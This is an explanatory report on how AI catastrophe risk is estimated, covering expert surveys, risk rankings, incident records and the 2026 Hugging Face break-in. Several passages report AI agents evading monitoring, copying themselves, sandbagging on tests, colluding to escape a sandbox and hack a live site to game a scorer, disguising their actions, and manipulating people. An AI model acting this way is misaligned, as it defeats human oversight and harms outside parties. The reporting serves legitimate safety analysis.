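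The median avoids this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast on the tournament's short-range questions was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. But the median works less well when a group is split in two. Among the 22 participants in the 2023 project, it falls in the gap between the sceptics' forecasts and those of the concerned. Inviting two more sceptics would have moved it into the sceptics' range without any new evidence about AI.

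People who trust one side more can also use a weighted average. Someone who gives the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% a 90% chance of being right, and the concerned group's 25% a 10% chance, still gets a risk of about 2.6%.

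## Rankings of many AI risks and official assessments

Forecasting panels mostly estimate the chance of one event, such as AI killing a tenth of humanity. A government dividing its attention between fraud, cyberattacks and loss of control needs to compare many risks on the same scale. In late 2025, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks in this way. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the experts saw at least a 10% chance that 18 of the risks would each cause a catastrophe within five years. NDTV compared this 10% with Hinton's estimate. The figure applies to each of the 18 risks separately, and the study gives no figure for AI as a whole.

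### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. After each round, the organisers show everyone how the group answered and the reasons people gave, without names, and anyone can revise their answers. Anonymity keeps a famous professor's opinion from carrying extra weight. The written reasons can also clear up disagreements that arose only because people read a question differently, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

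Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers, the raw comments, and summaries written by a language model. Each new survey came with their own earlier answers filled in. This saved time but also made it easy to leave an answer alone, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the expert reconsidered it.

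The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also approached people through professional networks and let people nominate themselves on a public form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited from the database or through colleagues' nominations, 163 (20%) took part. That is twice the response rate of AI Impacts' latest survey, but the pool was narrower. These experts work on AI's harms and, like AI safety researchers, are probably more worried than most. Only nine participants worked for a company building the most advanced AI.

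Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### The 24 risks

The list comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which groups its entries into seven domains:

| Domain | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; systems that work worse for some groups |
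| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security holes in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency |
| Society and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
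| Failures and limits of AI systems | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; harm to AI systems themselves; interactions among many AI systems |

The 24 risks differ in kind. Fraud is a harm, while "competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Such a race causes harm mostly through other risks on the list.

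Some entries also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both.

### What counts as a catastrophe

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how much harm they expected by September 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including democracy, privacy and the environment. For physical harm and financial loss, the levels were:

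| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

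A loss of $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, counts as catastrophic even if nobody dies. Putting it on the same level as a million deaths implies a value of $100,000 per life, which is very low. According to the study itself, the levels may not match across areas, and a permanent authoritarian regime, also at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

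The threshold for financial loss was originally $10 billion. The team raised it because pilot testers found it too low, and some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. As a result, no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

The top level also has no upper limit. An expert who gives a risk a 20% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of an expensive failure of the banking system or of human extinction, and readers can't tell which from the number. So none of the study's results can be used as a p(doom).

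### What the experts answered

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as before and add no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
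|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new panel at random from the real one and recalculating the average. They measure how much the result depends on which experts happened to answer, but not how wrong the experts might be as a group, so the true chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities could easily lie outside 16.9% to 26.4%. The intervals also overlap so much that the order of the five risks means little.

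The risks are ranked by average severity, which is the sum of each severity level multiplied by its probability, so a risk with a higher chance of catastrophe can rank below one with a lower chance. Suppose an expert gives levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 (catastrophic) of one risk probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and those of another 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. Both risks have an average severity of 3.5, but the first is twice as likely to be catastrophic. This explains how false information made the top five when AI pursuing its own goals, which had a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%), did not.

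The average also treats every step between levels as equal, which makes it a poor measure of expected harm. Moving from "negligible" to "minor" adds one point, and so does moving from "severe" to "catastrophic", although the first step can be the difference between a bruise and a broken leg and the second can be a difference of millions of deaths.

With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell for every risk but remained above 5%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12% each); and inequality and power centralisation (11% each). The biggest falls were among the risks that started highest. The experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or the estimates may have had further to fall. The description of the mitigations was so short that the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

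All 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of them, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, about half the share of the top choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this question but twentieth by severity, which suggests that some experts worry about things that the severity scale doesn't capture well.

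### How far the experts agreed

The panel agreed most about who is exposed and who should act. Experts rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A vulnerability rating counted as consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most experts chose the median itself. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

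The experts agreed much less about catastrophe, and differed most on the probability of the worst level, which is the number reported in the news. They disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and AI pursuing its own goals, where there are no past catastrophes to count. In comments on this last risk, some experts feared a rapid catastrophe, while others argued that AI has no real goals and that any harm would come from human values built into it. They still disagreed after three rounds of reading each other's reasons.

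Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not forecasters with a measured record, that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that experts may worry most about their own field. They add that the answers are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This agreement isn't very reassuring, because an order of magnitude either side of 10% runs from 1% to 100%.

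They also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, including guidelines for dams. That conclusion would probably hold even if the experts had overestimated the risk tenfold, just as an airline would ground the plane on a rough estimate.

### Why the 24 risks have no total

Combining the 24 numbers into one chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe requires an assumption about how the risks are related. Suppose, for simplicity, that 18 risks have a 10% chance each and the other six have 5%. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe makes the others no more or less likely, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 0.150 × 0.735 = 0.11. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 89%.

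If the risks overlap completely, the less likely catastrophes happen only if the more likely ones do. There is then a 5% chance that all 24 happen, a 5% chance that only 18 do, and a 90% chance that none do. The chance of at least one is 10%, the same as the chance of the most likely single catastrophe.

Both cases fit the experts' answers equally well and give the same expected number of catastrophes, 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1. If the risks are independent, these catastrophes are spread over most possible futures, and if they overlap, they are concentrated in a few. The chance of at least one catastrophe could also be higher than 89%, up to 100%, if the catastrophes tended to happen in different futures.

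The risks probably fall somewhere between complete overlap and independence, because many of them share causes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that companies race ahead and governments fail to respond. In that future, the 18 larger risks each have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and the six smaller ones 20%. Otherwise, none of them does. Each risk then has the same overall probability as before (0.25 × 40% = 10% and 0.25 × 20% = 5%). But at least one catastrophe is almost certain in that future, so the total chance is about 25%.

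The study doesn't provide enough information to choose between 10%, 25% and 89%, because it didn't collect estimates of how the risks depend on each other. Individual answers don't help either, since each expert rated only part of the list. The definitions also overlap, so one engineered pandemic could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, with competitive dynamics and governance failure as contributing causes.

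An estimate of 89% is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 forecasting panel, whose experts' answers implied about a 31% chance that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035. The MIT scale includes political and social harms that the panel left out, but those harms would have to be very likely to explain the difference.

MIT's web page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts the finding about 18 of the 24 risks at the top. The paper warns in a footnote that the experts did not assess the joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

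### Where AI ranks among the world's problems

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) compares AI with unrelated dangers, based on a survey of more than 1,300 leaders and experts about 33 global risks. It ranks "adverse outcomes of AI" 30th by severity over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. No other risk rises as far between the two lists.

In a single World Economic Forum survey, respondents ranked AI near the bottom of the list of risks for the near future and 25 places higher, near the top, for the 2030s. The Forum's press release announced that "AI anxiety soars", which could give the impression that AI had risen 25 places since an earlier survey.

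The World Economic Forum suggests that AI may rank low over two years because respondents think its dangers are still fairly distant, or because they see it as part of more immediate problems such as war and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, the rank depends on how the Forum divides up its list. Misinformation and cyber insecurity are listed separately and rank second and sixth over two years. The MIT list counts false information and cyberattacks among the risks of AI. If the Forum did the same, "AI" might be near the top of both of its lists.

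A rank also doesn't measure how large a risk is. AI ranks fifth on the World Economic Forum's ten-year list, behind extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical changes to the Earth's natural systems, and misinformation. This shows only that respondents considered those four risks more severe. A large gap in rank can also reflect a small difference in score. If the middle 25 risks all scored between 4.0 and 4.5 on some scale, half a point would be enough to move AI past all of them.

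AI can move up a risk ranking without anyone worrying about it more, because when one risk falls, another takes its place. Most environmental risks fell in the 2026 ranking for the two-year outlook as respondents turned to economic and political conflict, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026).

### An official assessment without a number

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, the participating countries commissioned a regular scientific review of advanced AI. It is somewhat like the UN climate panel's reports, rather than a survey or a ranking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

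The contributors include people on opposite sides of the arguments about AI. Hinton and Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Kapoor and Kasirzadeh were among the writers. Their disagreements make the points they could agree on more credible. They may also help explain why the report gives no overall probability of catastrophe, since the contributors would probably have struggled to agree on one.

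Bengio and colleagues describe how good the evidence is for each risk. They find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how often it happens are limited. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, though it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, while other studies found that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

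The evidence on loss of control is the hardest to interpret. Bengio and colleagues ask whether AI systems will be capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use those abilities, and whether people will give them the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own files to a new server. But models still failed at steps needed to keep running on their own, such as passing the identity checks required to rent computers.

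These tests are also less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and some have deliberately scored lower after encountering information that a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result can therefore mean that a model is harmless or that it detected the test, and more capable models may be harder to assess.

The report's 2026 edition covers only what it calls emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out because other assessments cover them, so their absence doesn't mean the experts consider them small.

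### Acting before the evidence is complete

AI systems change within months, while good evidence about their effects can take years. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The slow arrival of evidence also limits their own report, which covers research published before December 2025 and so could not include the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

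Part of the delay comes from secrecy. Companies know what data they trained a model on and which problems they found, but keep much of this to themselves, sometimes for legitimate commercial or security reasons. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would do so. The safeguards may have been an unnecessary expense, but conclusive evidence of the danger might have come only from an attack.

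The two possible mistakes also differ in how easy they are to correct. A government can repeal a bad rule, although rules tend to gain supporters. But a company can't take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download. This is a reason to require more evidence of safety before such a release than before an ordinary software update, though it doesn't establish how much more.

Governments don't always need an exact probability to decide. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and halves the chance of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. It is worth the money if the chance of an attack is above 2%, because half of 2% of $100 billion is $1 billion. Experts who say 5% and experts who say 20% should therefore both support it. But they would also need to know that the safeguard halves the chance, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well companies'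 safety measures work in the long term.

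## What incident records can show

Incident databases record cases in which AI has already caused harm or nearly did, whereas surveys and forecasts collect judgments about harm that may happen. The best-known database has 362 incidents for 2025, and Newswav, a news site, reports Stanford's 2026 finding that incidents have more than tripled since ChatGPT's launch. These figures are counts of news stories, which can triple even if the danger from AI has not grown.

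### Where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database opened in 2020. Its editors review submitted cases, which come mostly from news reports, and decide whether AI played a large enough part in each. According to Stanford HAI, the yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022, reached 233 in 2024 and rose 55% in 2025. The editors keep adding older cases, so these totals can still change.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to gather AI incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that average rate, it would collect about 3,900 a year, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

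The word "incident" covers a wide range of events. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database, number 1697, is about a Californian police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. It counts as one incident, just as a fatal crash would. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that in 2024 experts discussed how to define a "serious" incident but did not agree on a standard.

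Other collections are far larger. *Wenn KI versagt*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute, describes a new register of 25,824 records from seven collections, with some events recorded more than once. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm. The number of incidents can therefore be a few hundred or tens of thousands, depending on the definition.

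### More harm, more use or more reporting

The number of reported incidents is the product of three things: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use causes an incident, and what share of incidents gets reported. If use doubles and the share reported rises by 80%, the count will be 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 times as high, even though AI is as dangerous to use as before.

AI use has grown. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, cites Stanford's report as showing that 88% of organisations have adopted AI and that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* treats the rising incident count as a sign of this wider use.

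Reporting has probably grown too, since newspapers write far more about AI and its risks than they did before ChatGPT. A mistake that a journalist would have called a computer error in 2019 may now be reported as an AI incident. But many cases never reach a database. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases, so the true number of incidents is surely higher than the number recorded.

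Some of the increase must be new harm, because AI has made certain crimes much easier. In 2025, the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke out about criminals who had used fake videos of him to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him, leading one woman to nearly divorce her husband.

Stanford and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed businesses about AI incidents, so their figures don't depend on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported incidents, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, although companies can only report incidents they have noticed and are willing to admit.

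To find out whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use, someone would have to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Road safety officials divide deaths by the distance people drive, but nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. The number of users is not an adequate substitute, because one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe while another leaves a hundred agents running for a week. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical newsletter article, compares AI news to news about plane crashes, because nobody reports the times when everything worked.

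Tests have a known number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that the UK's AI Security Institute found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. The rate applies only to those models and tests, and people who design safety tests often choose situations likely to cause trouble.

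### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important case of 2026 also happened during a test. In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, including one it had built only for internal research. The company had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, but intended to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions. They exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, where they ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No human directed them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed its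 role on July 21.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had mostly received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. It found that the agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers, but reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained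 them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. The first press reports, for example in Fortune (2026), had said that the agents went to Hugging Face for the answers.

Some agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then joined in. Others refused to take part.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a hacking test, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI also did not run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day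 before the break-in.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. METR had limited independence because OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the report discloses any important removals. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their own actions. These problems make the details less certain, but there is little doubt about the main events, because Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own systems before it knew who was behind it.

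### What other developers disclosed

On August 5, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unauthorised actions, again during security tests. By late September, Cross had counted five known cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

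The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists later disclosures. In one, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person into approving malware. Anthropic found it "very difficult" to dissuade the model, even after telling it that real people were involved. In another, a much smaller Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam.

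The dates of these announcements can mislead. The model sent the false tip on July 18, but AI Central reports that Anthropic only discovered this on September 28. In September, the research group Transluce reported failed attempts in May and June to hack a Canadian government website. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in agent misbehavior in the autumn, partly because people had started looking for it.

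In October, a research company called Trajectory Labs gave agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for confidential data. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm. The OpenAI incident also began with an impossible task, but here the researchers had pushed the agents to persist, so the case is weak evidence of how agents behave in everyday use.

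### A warning shot or bad engineering

AI agents from several developers have now acted outside their limits on real networks, without anyone telling them to. When the International AI Safety Report came out in February, most of the evidence on loss of control was from laboratory tests. Experts disagree about whether this behaviour could lead to a global disaster.

OpenAI calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says that today's models already make loss-of-control incidents possible. The worried reading is that large numbers of agents cooperated, found previously unknown security flaws and continued for days before OpenAI noticed, and that future models will be better at all of this.

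Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, works at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She says that basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in, and that talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid blame while making its products look powerful. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar also treats the break-in as a problem of badly secured systems more than of AI goals, and objects to writers who describe the agents as if they had feelings.

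OpenAI's findings support Khlaaf on prevention. The company failed to run the monitoring, and it found that models can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. However, poor security explains only why the agents could get out, not why so many of them tried. It is also not very comforting that the attack was preventable when one of the richest AI companies in the world failed to prevent it.

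The sceptics have a stronger point about scale. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. To cause a global disaster by escaping human control, agents would have to keep running where nobody could switch them off. The International AI Safety Report found that models still failed at steps needed to do this.

Many small incidents don't necessarily mean a huge one is coming. Earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so seismologists can use small ones to estimate how often large ones will happen. But millions of car crashes happen every year without any of them killing a million people, because nothing makes one crash grow into thousands. Nobody knows whether AI incidents are more like earthquakes or car crashes. The comparison with earthquakes becomes more plausible if agents can copy themselves or recruit other agents.

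### Four years without a catastrophe

AI has not caused a global catastrophe in the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, whether the threshold is a million deaths or 800 million. This record alone does not establish that the yearly chance is small.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p every year, independent of other years, the probability of four years without one is (1 − p)⁴. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. The highest value not rejected solves (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, which gives a p of about 53%. At the 95% level, four years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with any yearly chance from zero to that limit.

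Such a short record can't exclude a yearly chance of 53%, though the true chance may be far lower. We would need about 28 quiet years to exclude a yearly chance above 10%, and about 300 to exclude one above 1%.

The quiet years are still some evidence. Someone might start out thinking that a yearly chance of 20% and one of 1% are equally likely to be correct. Four quiet years have a probability of 0.8⁴ = 41% if the yearly chance is 20%, and 0.99⁴ = 96% if it is 1%. After those four years, this person should lower the probability of the 20% figure from 50% to 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 0.96), or about 30%.

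But experts mostly disagree about much smaller numbers. Hinton's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, and the 0.38% by 2100 that superforecasters gave in 2022 is about 0.005% a year. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would lower their confidence in Hinton's only from 50% to 49% after four years in which nothing happened, because both estimates made that outcome likely.

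Incident records are even less informative about extinction. Anyone able to check them lives in a world where human extinction hasn't happened, so the records would show no extinction however high the risk had been.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which hardly anyone believes. Coxon and Hubinger both say that the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. If they are right, the record since 2022 provides little evidence about the risk from future AI. It is more useful for assessing risks that existing models pose, such as fraud.

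### Choosing past cases to compare with AI

When an event has never happened, forecasters often estimate its probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. An insurer does this when it prices a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers of the same age. But AI resembles several very different things, and each comparison gives a different estimate.

**Earlier technologies.** Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as a separate species. No technology has wiped out humanity, but if there have been, say, 20 comparable technologies, that record is still compatible with a risk of up to 14% from the next one, by the same calculation as before (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to the comparison itself. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from saying that AI's effects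 arrive gradually to saying that AI is continuous with past technologies, since a technology can spread slowly and still be unlike any before it.

The concerned experts in the 2023 forecasting project started by comparing AI risk to the extinction of other species. Australia lost most of its large mammals after humans arrived, which suggests that meeting a more intelligent species is extremely dangerous. But Africa kept most of its large mammals, and researchers still argue about how much of the loss elsewhere was due to changes in the climate. If we count all mammals instead, a typical species lasts roughly a million years, so its chance of dying out in any one year is about one in a million. The comparison is also limited because people design, test and train AI systems, and extinct animals had no such control over humans.

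Comparing AI with past technologies largely assumes that it will remain a tool, while comparing it with species assumes that it will act for itself. Experts disagree about which it will do, so past frequencies can't settle their argument.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the same calculation, 81 years without nuclear war are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 3.6%. Near-misses seem to add information because there have been several, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. But someone has to judge how close each one came to war. If there were ten and each had a 1% chance of ending in war, the chance of at least one war was about 10%. If each had a 30% chance, it was about 97%, and humanity was very lucky to avoid one.

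The limited damage from the break-in at Hugging Face has the same two possible explanations. Either such agents could do only limited damage, or these ones happened to be pursuing a test score.

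## Whether the global risk can be given as one number

Published estimates of the risk from AI run from well under 1% to more than 60%. The table lists the main ones. Evan Hubinger's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), and the figure for AI researchers comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Figures for groups are medians, except the MIT panel's, which is a mean.

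| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Within ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None | 10% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts), 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No deadline | None | 10% |
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | By 2070 | None | 5%, later over 10% |
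| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Concerned experts, 2023 project | Extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years | By 2100 | None | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 project | The same | By 2100 | None | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% |
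| LEAP experts, 2026 | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | None | 62% |
| MIT panel, 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | By September 2030 | No new safeguards | 21.5% |

### Different questions and real disagreement

One person could give both the 62% and the 0.38% estimates without contradiction, because the 62% is for an event that could kill 50 people and the 0.38% is for the near-total end of humanity. Someone who reads only the last column will overestimate how much these people disagree.

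We can estimate roughly how much each part of the question affects the answer. LEAP's experts, assuming rapid progress, gave 1% for a catastrophe by 2030 and 10% by 2100, so the period changed the answer tenfold. Assuming rapid instead of slow progress raised the figure for 2100 fivefold. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament thought the death of a tenth of humanity was four times as likely as extinction. If these effects multiplied, two people who agreed completely could give estimates that differed by a factor of 10 × 5 × 4 = 200. The three factors come from two groups, so 200 is only an illustration.

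The severity of the outcome makes such a large difference because killing most people is much easier than killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a catastrophe that killed billions would still not be extinction, and that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

Different questions can also hide disagreement. Hinton and the AI researchers both gave 10%, but Hinton was estimating the chance that everyone would be dead within ten years. The researchers' question had no deadline and included futures in which people survive but have no power, so a researcher who answered 10% might consider Hinton's number far too high. The superforecasters of 2022 gave extinction from AI a 0.03% chance by 2050, about 300 times lower than Hinton's figure even though it covers a longer period.

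*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers and got answers of about 10%. The researchers warn that these answers are not independent judgments and probably repeat published expert polls in the models' training data.

People can also echo each other's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how this might happen: a well-known thinker casually suggests 5%, others adjust their own guesses towards it, and soon 5% is the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead.

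Estimates differ widely even when people answer the same question. In the 2023 project, the final medians differed by a factor of about 170. Experts also disagree among themselves. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less, which is at least 48 times lower.

People disagree far less, in relative terms, about what AI will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The top quarter of experts gave probabilities of 81% or higher and the bottom quarter gave 30% or lower, and the ratio between those two figures is less than three. The comparison is a little unfair, because probabilities near 50% have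 less room to differ by large factors. Still, it suggests that the spread in estimates of extinction goes beyond the ordinary disagreement among experts on any hard question.

The estimate also depends on who answers, though this effect is hard to separate from others. Before the talk, the Harvard audience's mean estimate was about three times that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Besides self-selection, Kestin and Soares point to more than two years of AI progress between the surveys and to differences in question wording and how answers were collected.

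### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base decisions on any estimate of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. They do not object to forecasting as an academic activity, but they argue that a government owes people a justification when it limits their freedom. If it bans companies from publishing AI models for anyone to download, a forecast of 3% would do little to justify the ban to the developers it harms. People would likewise want evidence before accepting two professors' claim that there is an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years.

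According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

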